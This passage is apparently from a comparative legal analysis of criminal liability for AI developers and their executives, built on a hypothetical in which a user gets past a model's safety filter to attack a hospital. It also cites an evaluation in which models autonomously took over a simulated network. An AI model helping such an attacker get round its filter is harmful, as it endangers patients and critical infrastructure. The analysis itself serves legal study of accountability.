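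Critics point out that the first paragraph may encourage a company to conceal the offender, since the company risks only a capped fine while an executive may go to prison. The opposite danger is that the company keeps careful records of junior employees' work and offers one of those employees to prosecutors. Neither outcome depends much on whether the company took reasonable care.

### Attribution in the hospital case

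In Italy or Spain, the developer would not be convicted of causing the patient's death by negligence, however badly it was organised. Italy holds companies liable for negligent killing only when it results from a breach of workplace safety rules, which did not happen here, and Spain's code does not hold them liable for it at all. Companies can be convicted of computer attacks in both countries, but the user who attacked the hospital does not work for the developer.

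| Rule | Does it cover the negligent killing of the patient? | How the company's organisation matters | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, offence by a senior manager | No | An effective programme is part of a defence | The company |
| Italy, offence by a subordinate | No | Poor supervision must have made the offence possible | The prosecution |
| Spain, Article 31 bis | No | The absence of effective controls is part of the company's offence | The prosecution, under ruling 154/2016 |
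| Switzerland, Article 102, first paragraph | Yes | Poor organisation must prevent identification of the offender | The prosecution |

If Italy extended its list to all negligent killing, the offence would be fairly simple to attribute to the developer, because the release committee's members would probably count as senior managers and a faster launch would be an advantage to the company. The developer would then have to show that its programme had suitable rules for handling test reports and that an independent body had checked whether the committee followed them. The defence would fail if the rules let the committee approve a launch without evidence that the filter worked, but the developer would have a better chance of acquittal if the committee had knowingly broken a rule requiring that evidence.

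In Switzerland, the committee's minutes might protect the developer. If they show who approved the launch and what each member had read, prosecutors can charge the members they consider negligent, and the first paragraph of Article 102 no longer applies. The developer is at greater risk of liability if it kept no minutes and its employees give conflicting accounts of who made the decision.

The prosecution would still have to show that somebody at the developer was negligent. The Swiss Post judgment dealt with the second paragraph of Article 102, but its reasoning suggests that a court cannot combine several people's harmless mistakes into a crime. The article therefore helps the prosecution when there is an offender whom nobody can identify, but probably not when responsibility is spread so widely that there is no offender.

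### Italy's AI law

Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, added a deepfake offence to the Italian criminal code. Article 612-quater punishes anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by passing on or publishing, without that person's consent, images, video or voices falsified with AI. The material must be able to deceive people about whether it is genuine. Conviction requires intent and carries one to five years in prison. The offence fits an advertising agency that publishes a fake recording of a celebrity better than it fits a developer whose customer used its model to make the recording.

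The same law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), required the government to create further offences within twelve months. These were to centre on the "failure to adopt or update safety measures" for producing, releasing and professionally using AI systems, where the failure created a concrete danger to life, to individual or public safety, or to the security of the state. The government could punish both intentional and negligent failures. The criminal lawyer Picotti criticised the mandate in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* for lacking clear criteria.

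The government met the deadline with Legislative Decree 160/2026, which came into force on 30 September 2026 and added Article 437-bis to the criminal code, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The draft sent to parliament in June, Governo italiano's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), punishes anyone who "fails to adopt the technical safety measures" required for high-risk AI systems. The article also covers failures of human oversight. The basic penalty is one to five years in prison, rising to two to eight years if the danger is to the security of the state.

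The offence does not require anyone to be hurt, so a prosecutor can avoid the difficulty of proving that a missing safeguard caused a death. But the omission must have created a real danger. Rinaldini, who worked from the draft, explains that negligence carries a reduced penalty and is enough only if it is gross, a threshold borrowed from Italian law on medical errors. Rinaldini welcomes these limits but warns that courts could undo them by treating every serious technical failure as gross negligence.

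The decree also added both AI offences to the list of crimes for which companies can be liable, in a new Article 25-vicies of Decree 231. Rinaldini gives the fines as 200 to 700 units for the deepfake offence and 600 to 1,000 units for Article 437-bis. A judge normally sets each unit between €258 and €1,549 according to the company's finances, so the maximum for Article 437-bis is about €1.5 million. Courts can also bar the company from public contracts, subsidies and advertising, but cannot close down its business.

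Article 437-bis partly fills the gap in Italy's list, but probably not for the hospital case. It applies only to systems classed as high-risk under the EU's 2024 AI Act. That category depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or acting as a safety component in critical infrastructure. One user's attack on a hospital does not make a general-purpose model offered to the public high-risk, even if its developer knew that it could help with such attacks. The mandate referred to AI systems in general, so this restriction was the government's choice.

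The result could change if the developer had sold a system, built on the model, for deciding which emergency patients to treat first, a use that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Gross negligence would be easier to argue if the developer had ignored its testers' warning about that system. Even then, the defence could argue that the draft requires only measures suited to preventing malfunctions or alterations in how the system works. A filter that lets through a request it should block has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, but a court would have to decide whether the article also covers a system that works as designed and gives a criminal useful help.

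## Officers: who is punished personally

Prosecutors in Italy, Spain or Japan could not charge the developer in the hospital case with causing the patient's death by negligence, but they could charge the people who launched the model. In France, Indonesia and Germany, they could pursue both those people and the company. A senior title is not enough for a conviction, so the prosecution has to connect each defendant to the death. There are four main ways to do so:

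- the defendant's own act, such as switching off the filter;
- an order to somebody else, such as telling an engineer to switch it off;
- an omission, if the defendant had a legal duty to prevent the harm; or
- a failure to supervise the people who caused it.

Omissions are the hardest cases, because criminal law usually punishes people for failing to act only if they had a special duty to do so. German lawyers call a person with this duty a guarantor. Someone can acquire it by creating a danger or taking on the job of controlling it. In Germany, failure to supervise is a regulatory offence for which the manager can be fined personally. Elsewhere, prosecutors usually have to show that the poor supervision was negligent and led to a death.

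### The leather-spray judgment

The best-known case on omissions by company directors is the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990) of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court. A company made sprays for shoes and leather and sold them through two subsidiaries. From late autumn 1980, customers reported coughing, fever and trouble breathing after using the sprays. Doctors usually found fluid in the patients' lungs, and some patients needed intensive care.

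The company changed the recipe, went back to an earlier supplier and briefly stopped selling some of the sprays, but the reports continued. On 12 May 1981 its four managing directors held a special meeting. The head of the central laboratory told them that tests had found nothing toxic and that there was no reason for a recall. He proposed further tests by an outside institute and better warnings on the cans. The directors unanimously accepted his proposal and agreed to consider a recall only if the tests revealed a "genuine product defect" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The heads of the two subsidiaries adopted the decision, and more people fell ill. The company recalled the sprays in September 1983, after federal health authorities intervened.

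A court in Mainz convicted two of the directors and the heads of both subsidiaries. It treated four injuries before the meeting as negligent and 38 injuries after it as intentional. Nobody wanted to hurt customers, but by then the defendants knew enough to have *dolus eventualis*. Three received suspended prison sentences of 12 to 18 months, and the fourth was fined. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld these convictions with minor corrections but acquitted the head of the laboratory, whom the Mainz court had convicted of aiding the directors.

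Scientists never identified the harmful substance. The judges accepted that the sprays had caused the injuries because the trial court, with expert help, had ruled out every other explanation.

Ten of the 38 later injuries came from sprays that the company made or sold after the meeting, and the court treated those sales as the directors' own acts. The other 28 came from cans that were already in the shops. For these injuries, the directors were guilty only if they had a duty to recall the cans. The court held that they did, because they had created the danger by putting harmful goods on the market. The duty applied even if they had not been careless when the cans were sold. They could not wait for chemists to find the cause or for the authorities to demand a recall. They also could not put the cost of a recall or the damage to the company's reputation ahead of their customers' health.

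The Bundesgerichtshof held each director liable even if the others would have outvoted a proposal for a recall. It corrected the Mainz court by finding that no director could have ordered a recall alone. But each had to do everything possible and reasonable to get the board to order one, and none had tried. For the intentional injuries, the unanimous decision made the directors joint offenders, so each was liable for what all of them had failed to do.

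For the four negligent injuries, which involved no joint decision, the court reasoned that when a measure needs several people's cooperation, everyone who withholds their part is a cause of its failure. Otherwise each director could escape liability by pointing to the equally wrongful inaction of the others. This is hard to reconcile with the court's usual test, under which an omission is a cause only if the missing act would have prevented the harm. But that test would make each member of a majority for a wrong decision safer from liability as the majority grew.

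The division of work among the directors did not excuse them either. One was in charge of chemistry and another of administration, but a series of injuries from a mass-produced product concerned the whole company, so all of them had to deal with it.

### Keeping a model online after warnings

Suppose the developer's monitoring team tells the release committee that users are getting past the filter. The committee agrees to leave the model online while engineers work on a fix, and the attack on the hospital happens a week later.

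If the model runs on the developer's own servers, every answer it gives after the meeting resembles a spray sold after 12 May. The prosecution could treat the continued service as an act and would not need to rely on a duty to recall. That duty would matter if the developer had published the model's weights, the files anyone can use to run a copy. The developer cannot delete those copies, but the German court asked what influence the company still had in practice. A developer could at least warn users and stop distributing the files.

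A committee member could not avoid liability by arguing that the vote would have gone the same way without them. A member who thought the model should be withdrawn would have to say so, vote for withdrawal and probably take the matter to the chief executive. The leather-spray judgment does not settle whether the member would also have to resign or alert the authorities, because none of the directors in that case had taken even the first step.

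The committee would have more options than the directors had. The court insisted on a recall because new warning labels could not reach cans already in the shops. A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once, so it might be enough to block all requests about hacking or limit them to vetted customers. A committee that chose one of these measures would have a much better defence than one that waited for a repair.

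The committee's best argument is that the leather-spray customers were using the product as intended. The court noted that misuse could have removed the directors' responsibility even though the spray would still have caused the injury, and a cyberattack is misuse. The testers' warning about this misuse weakens the argument, but the leather-spray judgment is still not a precedent for crimes committed by users. Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, examines how this branch of German law applies to AI products and treats individual duties among many contributors as one of the main problems.

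### Which posts carry a duty to act

In *BGH 5 StR 394/08* (2009), the Bundesgerichtshof held that the head of internal audit at a public body can have a duty to stop fraudulent billing. The defendant ran the audit and legal departments of Berlin's street-cleaning service, and his duty came from the task he had taken on. *Zivilrechtliche Haftung der Compliance-Agenten* (Rieble 2010) reports that the defendant did nothing after noticing that the finance director was defrauding customers, which made him guilty of aiding the fraud.

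The court remarked in passing that compliance officers generally have such a duty. Mondaq's *Relief for managers regarding liability vis à vis third parties* describes a 2012 ruling in which another panel of the same court took a narrower view of the liability of managers who knowingly ignore offences. German courts also limit a superior's duty to offences connected with the business. These cases concern crimes by colleagues, so they do not oblige a head of safety to prevent crimes by users. But they suggest that a person's duty depends on the work they have actually taken on, which differs between posts at a developer.

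| Post | Possible source of a duty | What it would probably require after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Running the company that created the danger | Restrict or withdraw the model |
| Board member | Shared responsibility for a problem that affects the whole company | Raise the matter and press for a decision |
| Release committee member | Taking on the decision to launch or withdraw models | Read the report and argue for suitable measures |
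| Head of safety | Taking on the task of finding and reporting dangers | Report accurately to those who can act, and use any power to stop a release |
| Researcher | Usually only the researcher's own tests or code | Report the results honestly |

A board member who only oversees management has a weaker duty than the leather-spray directors, who ran their company day to day. But that member may still have to act if they learn that management is ignoring a serious danger.

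### France Télécom: a company policy as an executive's crime

In a January ruling, the Cour de cassation (2025) upheld the convictions of four former executives of the telecoms company France Télécom for harm caused by a policy that covered its entire workforce. From 2006 the company tried to shed 22,000 of about 120,000 staff. Most were civil servants whom it could not make redundant. In October 2006 its leaders required managers to meet the target by any means. They tied managers' pay to the number of departures and trained them to push people out. Local managers imposed transfers, overloaded some staff and left others with no work.

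Six trade unions issued a formal warning about employees' health in July 2007. The company learned of four suicides in May 2008 alone, but continued the programme until the end of that year. The chief executive and the head of French operations each received a suspended one-year sentence and a €15,000 fine for harassment. The Union syndicale Solidaires' *Harcèlement moral* (2025) names the chief executive as Didier Lombard. Two executives below them received shorter suspended sentences for complicity. The company had not appealed against its own conviction.

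Lombard argued that only the company could be liable for a policy adopted by its collective bodies, and that he had never worked with the victims and had merely taken part in a shared decision. The judges rejected this defence and upheld the finding that he had helped to design the policy, ordered managers to apply pressure and monitored the results despite the warnings. One of the accomplices, who had passed departure targets down to regional directors, was liable even for effects that appeared after she had left her post.

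This reasoning would help a prosecutor against an AI executive who set a launch date that staff had to meet regardless of test results, and kept to it despite written warnings. A shared decision can be each participant's own act, and warnings can prove what the participants knew. The executive could not rely on the absence of earlier AI cases. The court accepted that judges may apply an existing offence to a new situation if doing so fits the substance of the offence and was reasonably foreseeable, particularly to executives with access to lawyers.

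But the offence itself does not fit the hospital case. French law defines workplace harassment as repeated conduct that aims to degrade working conditions or has that effect. The victims must also belong to the same working community as the offender, which a hospital patient does not. The Cour de cassation's *Reconnaissance du harcèlement moral institutionnel* (2025), a press summary, also stresses that the executives acted knowingly, whereas a charge over the patient's death would probably rest on negligence.

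The court also did not convict anyone of causing the suicides. According to ETUI's *France Télécom ‘They really threw a spanner in the works’* (2023), the investigation identified 39 victims, 19 of whom had killed themselves, but the authorities dropped the more serious allegations of manslaughter and endangering life. French prosecutors would have to prove a deliberate breach or serious fault to convict anyone who contributed only indirectly to the patient's death.

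### When delegation protects an officer

An executive may argue in defence that someone else was responsible for safety. French courts have accepted this defence since 1902, provided the executive had actually delegated the necessary powers. Le Club des juristes (2015), a legal think tank, traces the requirements that the delegate have the competence, authority and means to do the job to a group of rulings from March 1993.

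Travail & Sécurité (2017), a magazine on workplace safety, collects cases in which delegation failed:

- **Competence:** a 21-year-old site manager had been with the company for less than a year.
- **Authority:** a manager only passed on instructions from superiors.
- **Means:** a production director could not approve spending on staff training or on bringing machines up to standard.
- **Scope:** a site manager received "total" control of a building site on the day he was hired, which the judges found too vague.

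Delegation need not be in writing, but it must be reasonably stable, so a chief executive cannot hand over responsibility just before a risky launch. Even a valid delegation covers only the delegated task. A chief executive who personally overrules the delegate is responsible for that decision, and may be guilty of manslaughter if it amounts to a serious fault. The leather-spray judgment reaches a similar result for a different reason, which is that directors could not leave a crisis to one department.

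### A head of safety who cannot stop a release

In the hospital case, a head of safety with no power to delay the launch is unlikely to be the right person to convict for approving it. Under the French rules, responsibility would stay with the executives. A German court would also struggle to find a breach of duty if the head of safety gave the committee an accurate warning instead of keeping quiet like the Berlin auditor.

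An invalid delegation is no defence, however, if the head of safety did something wrong within the limits of the job, such as removing the warning from the report or certifying a filter that nobody had tested. Travail & Sécurité describes a team leader whom a French court held responsible for ordering a subordinate to work at height without protection, although his employer had not validly delegated its powers to him. The head of safety could be convicted alongside the committee, or alone if the committee reasonably relied on the false certificate.

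Bad advice does not automatically excuse the officers who follow it. The directors in the leather-spray case rejected a recall on the advice of the head of their laboratory, and the court convicted them and acquitted him. They had already received enough reports of injuries to see that his reassurance did not justify waiting.

### Arguments for and against personal liability

The main argument for punishing officers is that a company can pass a fine on to its shareholders while the executive who took the risk may keep a bonus, whereas a criminal record or prison sentence stays with the person who made the decision. The threat of prosecution might not have changed the leather-spray directors' minds, since tests had found nothing toxic and the head of their laboratory had advised against a recall. None of the leather-spray defendants or the four France Télécom executives received an immediate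 prison term in these rulings, so any deterrent came mostly from the trial and the conviction. Workplace deaths fell slightly under South Korea's law, which threatens chief executives with prison, but this is only weak evidence of deterrence.

Critics fear that prosecutors will choose scapegoats. Hadylaya cites the legal scholar Herbert Packer, who warned that criminal penalties lose legitimacy when the state uses them to make up for failed regulation instead of punishing blameworthy conduct. The Japanese transport cases partly support the fear of scapegoating, since courts convicted the president of a small bus company but acquitted the former presidents of JR West, although the two accidents had different causes.

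Personal liability might also discourage good people from taking safety posts, though this is difficult to measure because people who turn down a job rarely say why publicly. The effect could be a problem for AI developers, because a head of safety who can veto releases can prevent more harm than one who only writes reports, but is also more exposed to prosecution when a release goes wrong. A developer could reduce that risk by giving the head of safety enough staff, time and access to test results to use the veto properly, and by recording any decision to overrule it.

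## Death or injury caused by negligence

The obvious charge over the patient's death is causing death by negligence, which is an offence in all eight countries. The prosecution would have to show that someone took less care than the law required, could have foreseen the danger, and caused the death through that lack of care. It would also have to explain why the user, who deliberately attacked the hospital, is not the only person responsible.

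### Permitted risk

Car manufacturers know from accident statistics that some of the cars they sell will kill people. They are not guilty of those deaths if they build the cars properly, because the law accepts the danger that remains when an activity is useful and everyone involved has taken the required precautions. Criminal lawyers call this permitted risk. Releasing a general-purpose model is also lawful and useful, so a death that results from it is not automatically a crime.

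In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou explains that the permission lasts only while people have good reason to trust the precautions, which must keep up with the state of the art. The doctrine also leaves some victims with injuries for which nobody is held responsible. Legislators have to decide how much danger is acceptable before they know how dangerous the technology is.

Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, uses permitted risk to argue against strict criminal liability for harm caused by AI. Such liability would punish developers for taking risks the law allows. Fateh-Moghadam would apply ordinary negligence, since developers can make recognisable mistakes in modelling, choosing training data and evaluating whether the result is safe. They could usually discover these mistakes before launch. A committee that approves a filter nobody has properly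 tested makes a mistake in evaluating safety.

Milan Schäfer's book on criminal law and deep neural networks offers a more precise test, which Schiemann (2025) describes in a review titled *Milan Schäfer*. Under this test, a developer is not negligent if the system makes no more errors in extensive and suitable tests than a human or any better technical alternative, and the developer has taken every reasonable step to reduce the risk. The first condition suits software that reads X-rays, but it is little use in the hospital case, because a model that gives an attacker good instructions has not made an error of that kind. The second condition does fit that case, because the committee could have restricted help with hacking until engineers had tested the filter.

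### The AI Act as a measure of care

Courts often use safety statutes and technical standards to decide what care was necessary. Breaking such a rule suggests negligence, and following it is a good defence, though not a conclusive one. Sachoulidou is wary of standards that industry helps to write, because companies may care more about keeping costs down than about protecting the public.

The most detailed rules for frontier developers are in the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025 it has imposed special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must:

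- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user might;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission; and
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since August 2026. They apply to a US developer that offers its model in the EU.

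A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories must always examine four risks, one of which is that the model will enable large-scale cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. They must set limits for each risk in advance and may release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Their safeguards must withstand users' attempts to get around them.

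By this standard, the release committee was probably careless if nobody had tested the filter against the attacks in the testers' report, because the committee then had no basis for judging the risk acceptable. If engineers had tested the filter thoroughly and the user found a way around it that nobody had thought of, the death could fall within permitted risk.

Ibold, who worked from the version of the Act that negotiators agreed in December 2023, would judge care mainly by the Act's technical duties where they cover the product, but does not think they fully bind a criminal court. Only rules meant to make a product safer count, so a record-keeping rule that mainly helps the authorities find out who was responsible does not define the care the developer owed the patient. Where the Act has no suitable rule, the court has to weigh the product's benefits against its dangers. Ibold argues that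 makers of AI products have a heightened duty to learn about risks and a duty to provide updates.

The Act does not apply in Switzerland, Indonesia, Japan or South Korea, but courts there could treat the Code as evidence of what careful developers do. South Korea has its own AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, which requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks.

### How specific the danger must be

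A defendant does not have to foresee exactly how the harm will happen. Japan's Supreme Court held this in December 2000, in a case about a fire in the Ikoma railway tunnel. A contractor joining power cables had left out a small copper earthing plate. Current that should have gone to earth slowly burned a conducting path through the connector and eventually started a fire. The contractor could not have predicted this process but could have predicted a fire, which was enough for negligence. By the same reasoning, the committee did not need to know how the model's internal calculations would produce working instructions for an attack.

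The danger itself must be fairly specific, however, and this requirement defeated the prosecutions over Japan's two best-known recent disasters.

In 1996 JR West rebuilt a curve on the Fukuchiyama line, reducing its radius from 600 to 304 metres. According to the charge set out by Okabe (2018), a rush-hour train could overturn on the new curve at 105 to 110 km/h, although the limit on the straight track just before it was 120 km/h. In April 2005 a train derailed there, killing 106 passengers and the driver. The Japan Times (2013) pointed out that an automatic braking system at the curve could have prevented the accident.

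Prosecutors charged only the director who had been in charge of safety and later became president. He had known of an earlier derailment on another line and had said that automatic braking would prevent such accidents. A court in Kobe acquitted him in 2012 because the evidence did not show that he had recognised the danger. As Maeda (2017) recounts, prosecutors twice declined to charge three other presidents, but a panel of citizens twice voted for prosecution, which forced a trial. The Supreme Court upheld their acquittals in June 2017. JR West had more than 2,000 similar curves, and no law at the time required automatic braking on them. The presidents' knowledge that a train can derail if it takes a curve much too fast was not enough to convict them.

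The Fukushima executives had received a more specific warning. In 2008 a subsidiary of the power company TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the nuclear plant, which stood on ground 10 metres above the reference level. The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the site, cut off the power and led to explosions. The charges covered 13 injuries and the deaths of 44 people, many of them elderly, during or after the evacuation.

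The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former vice presidents on 5 March 2025. It agreed with the lower courts that the executives had no information showing a "realistic possibility" of such a tsunami. The calculation relied on a 2002 government earthquake assessment that its publishers had rated low in reliability and that neither nuclear regulators nor local authorities had fully adopted. The acquittals became final six days after the ruling, and The Japan Times (2025) noted that the trial had ended with no one held criminally responsible for the disaster.

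The available precautions also mattered. The prosecution did not prove that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall in time, so its case depended on a duty to shut the plant down. The appeal court reasoned that a duty to take such a drastic step required a high degree of foreseeability, especially because the company was legally obliged to supply electricity. Maeda, in a commentary for Thomson Reuters (2025), considers the decision consistent with earlier rulings, which also took the value of the activity into account.

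Executives are sometimes convicted in such cases. In May 2026 the Tokyo High Court upheld prison sentences of three years for the president of the bus company in the Karuizawa crash and four years for its operations manager. They ran a small firm and were responsible for a driver whose inexperience with large buses was a much more specific danger than one curve among thousands.

### What a developer can foresee in 2026

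The release committee had better information than the executives of JR West or TEPCO. The testers had themselves obtained the dangerous help from the model and could repeat the experiment, whereas TEPCO could not test the prediction of a tsunami. JR West's defence would also be less convincing for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. JR West's presidents would have had to pick out one curve from thousands, but a single filter stood between every user and the model's hacking abilities, so the committee did not need to know which hospital a user would attack. Delaying a launch is a much lighter precaution than closing a nuclear power station, so it should require less certainty about the danger.

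Developers also receive such warnings from outside their companies. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

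A defence lawyer would stress that in the test OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The results therefore do not show that a filter will fail or that a real hospital will be defenceless. But they make it hard to dismiss serious attacks with a model's help as speculation, and they show how much depends on the filter. They would not count against a committee that had approved its model before such evidence existed, unless the committee later learned of the danger and kept the model online.

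Justice Kusano agreed with the acquittals in the Fukushima case but wrote in a separate opinion that TEPCO should have promptly reported the calculation to the government. Kusano suggested that prosecutors could have treated the failure to do so as the negligent act, though they would have had to examine carefully whether the government would have acted. TEPCO waited more than two years and ten months, until four days before the tsunami, to report the calculation. An earlier report might have led the government to order protective measures. All the reactors concerned would then have been out of operation within 13 months, because a regular inspection could not end until the work was complete.

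An AI developer could face the same argument. Signatories of the Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. If the developer left the testers' warning out of that report, prosecutors could say that the omission had prevented the AI Office from intervening. They would still have to show that the office would otherwise have intervened in time.

### Causation without a known mechanism

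Nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at a particular answer, but a prosecutor may not need that explanation to prove causation. In the leather-spray case, the German courts established causation by ruling out every other explanation. The Bundesgerichtshof went further in August 1995, in a case about wood preservatives that people had used inside their homes and blamed for various illnesses. Scientists disagreed about whether and how the chemicals caused the illnesses. The court held that judges may find causation without knowing the mechanism or excluding every other possible cause. They must be convinced, after assessing the scientific findings together with all the other evidence, that the product contributed to the illness. The court nevertheless set aside two managers' convictions because of a procedural error, and the case ended without a conviction.

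Schäfer applies the same idea to neural networks. As Schiemann summarises the argument, a model's opacity leaves only the "how" of causation unexplained. The developer's act is a cause if the system would not have done the damage had the developer never released it.

The hospital case is easier to prove than the wood-preservative case in one respect. If the model runs on the developer's servers, investigators may find a record of the conversation and can compare the model's instructions with the traces left on the hospital's computers. If the user ran a downloaded copy, there may be no such record.

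### Whether proper care would have saved the patient

It is harder to prove that the lack of care made a difference. German courts ask whether the victim would have died even if the defendant had behaved properly. In the classic case, from 1957, a lorry driver overtook a drunken cyclist too closely and killed him. The Bundesgerichtshof ruled out a conviction because the cyclist would probably have swerved under the lorry even if the driver had kept a proper distance. In the hospital case, the defence would argue that the user could also have got past a properly tested filter. The engineers could test that claim by giving the user's exact requests to an improved version. The results would be unusually good evidence, although a determined user might have rephrased the requests.

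In the prosecution of Air France and Airbus over flight 447, the trial court acquitted both companies because the causal link was not certain. The Cour d'appel de Paris convicted them after considering what would have happened without each failing. It found that a suitable stall recovery procedure would have allowed the crew to react correctly, and experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. If Airbus had rated the probe failure "dangerous" instead of "major", regulators could have ordered better training and the aircraft would not have been flying. When it announced its appeal, Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutor's earlier submissions and the investigating judges' decision to drop the case.

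The defence in the hospital case could also argue that the user would have managed without the model. It might cite *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. A defence expert could infer that dangerous-looking answers often give little practical help to the people who receive them.

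The prosecution could reply that the trial used models from mid-2025 and concerned laboratory work, which takes manual skill, whereas a model can write and run the code for a cyberattack itself. A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the help had no effect, and an average across 153 people is weak evidence about one attacker. Evidence about this user would be much more useful, such as failed attempts before the conversation and a successful attack that followed the model's instructions step by step.

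The developer would also have a weak defence in Germany if it argued that the user could have found the same help elsewhere, perhaps from a rival's model. In a 2003 case before the Bundesgerichtshof, doctors at a psychiatric hospital had let a dangerous patient go out alone, and he killed two people. A lower court acquitted the doctors because the patient could have broken out through the hospital's poorly secured windows anyway. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the acquittal, holding that judges must consider only the escape that actually happened. For the same reason, the developer could not rely on a rival's model that the user never used. The developer would still be innocent if the user already knew everything the model explained, because the model's help would then have contributed nothing.

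### The dispute over German law

Schäfer concludes that existing German criminal law can largely deal with neural networks. The main gap concerns people who make a mistake while working on part of a system but neither release the system nor approve their part for the next stage. It may be impossible to prove that their mistake affected the outcome. Schäfer would leave these few cases unpunished. Schiemann agrees and doubts that such conduct deserves punishment at all.

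Fateh-Moghadam also considers the existing law adequate. Prosecutors often struggle to prove that a doctor's mistake killed a patient, and few people regard the resulting acquittals as an intolerable gap in the law. Fateh-Moghadam therefore has doubts about the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf's proposal for a new offence of marketing dangerous AI systems without adequate safeguards. The offence would require a death, but prosecutors would not have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented it.

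Ibold thinks the gap is larger. Employees are entitled to rely on colleagues in other specialised teams, so a dangerous combination of decisions may not be any individual's fault. The opacity of AI also makes it harder to prove that a particular breach of duty led to the harm. Some German scholars would allow a conviction if proper care would have reduced the risk, even if it might not have prevented the harm. Ibold accepts that this would solve many problems of proof but does not consider it a legitimate reading of the law. Ibold also rejects criminal liability without fault and prefers regulatory fines on companies, modelled on EU competition law. Such fines would stop a company from benefiting from confusion within its own organisation.

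In the hospital case, Schäfer's optimism seems justified for the release committee, whose members had the warning and decided to launch. Ibold's concern applies more to the engineers, each of whom may have built only a small part of the filter. The AI Act's fines on providers of general-purpose models now come close to what Ibold proposed, but they punish breaches of the Act, not the death itself.

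### The user's deliberate crime

People are normally entitled to assume that others will not commit serious crimes. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer is not guilty if the customer kills someone with it. The killing is the customer's own act because the customer freely chose it, even though the sale was one of its causes.

This changes if the defendant had a duty to prevent that kind of crime. In 2009 a teenager killed 15 people in and near the German town of Winnenden with a pistol that his father had left unlocked. The father was guilty of causing the deaths by negligence, because the rules on storing guns exist to keep them away from people who might misuse them. The same reasoning applies to the psychiatric hospital case, because doctors must protect the public from dangerous patients when deciding whether to release them.

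A frontier developer is somewhere between the shopkeeper and the father. Most of its users are harmless, and it knows almost nothing about them. But the AI Act requires it to reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice lists help with cyberattacks as one of them. This risk arises mainly when a user decides to commit a crime. If such a crime automatically relieved the developer of responsibility, the duty would not matter in a negligence case.

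The defence has a good answer, because the Code addresses large-scale attacks and an attack on one hospital may not be large enough. On Ibold's view that only rules with the right protective purpose count, the developer could argue that the Code is not meant to protect an individual patient from an individual attacker. The prosecution could point to the Code's reference to critical infrastructure, the general duty to make products safe, and the committee's decision to install a filter against exactly this misuse. I expect a court to be more receptive to the prosecution here because the testers' warning specifically mentioned hospitals.

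Schäfer points out that an AI system is not a responsible third party whose intervention breaks the chain of causation, so the developer cannot shift responsibility to the model. Schäfer would usually acquit the developer if a well-informed user knowingly put themselves in danger, but the patient never agreed to any risk. The Paris judgment on flight 447 also gives the prosecution some support, because the appeal judges rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash. But the pilots made mistakes under pressure, while the user in the hospital case was trying to do harm.

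### The eight countries compared

On the basic facts, negligence is easiest to argue if the committee approved the launch without evidence that the filter worked. The table assumes that it did so and that the prosecution can prove the user relied on the model's help.

| Country | Main obstacle | Officers | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | A certain link between the untested filter and the death | Guilty only of a deliberate breach or serious fault | Could be guilty of ordinary negligence |
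| Indonesia | Little case law under a Code in force since January 2026 | Could be guilty | Could be guilty |
| Germany | Proof that a tested filter would have stopped the user | Could be guilty | Fine only |
| Japan | Proof that the danger was specific and realistic | Could be guilty | Not liable for this offence |
| South Korea | Proof of individual negligence; a model is probably not a "product" | Could be guilty | Probably not liable |
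| Italy | Whether the user's attack was sufficient by itself to cause the death | Could be guilty | Not liable for this offence |
| Spain | Whether the negligence was more than minor | Could be guilty | Not liable for this offence |
| Switzerland | Whether the attack was so exceptional that it outweighs the developer's negligence | Could be guilty | Liable only if poor organisation hides the offender |

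The developer is most likely to be convicted in France, because ordinary negligence by the committee would be enough there even if it caused the death only indirectly. But the Cour de cassation has not yet ruled on flight 447. If it requires stronger proof that better precautions would have prevented the crash, prosecutors in the hospital case will need convincing evidence that a properly tested filter would have stopped this particular user.

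## Unlawful output and crimes committed by users

Some text and images are illegal in themselves, so a developer can face a criminal case over its model's output even if nobody is physically hurt. Carelessness can support a charge over the patient's death in the hospital case, but it is not normally enough for these offences. Prosecutors usually have to show that the developer committed the offence intentionally or knowingly helped a user commit it. Paris prosecutors are pursuing both approaches against X, Elon Musk's social network, and xAI, which developed X's chatbot, Grok.

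### The Paris investigation

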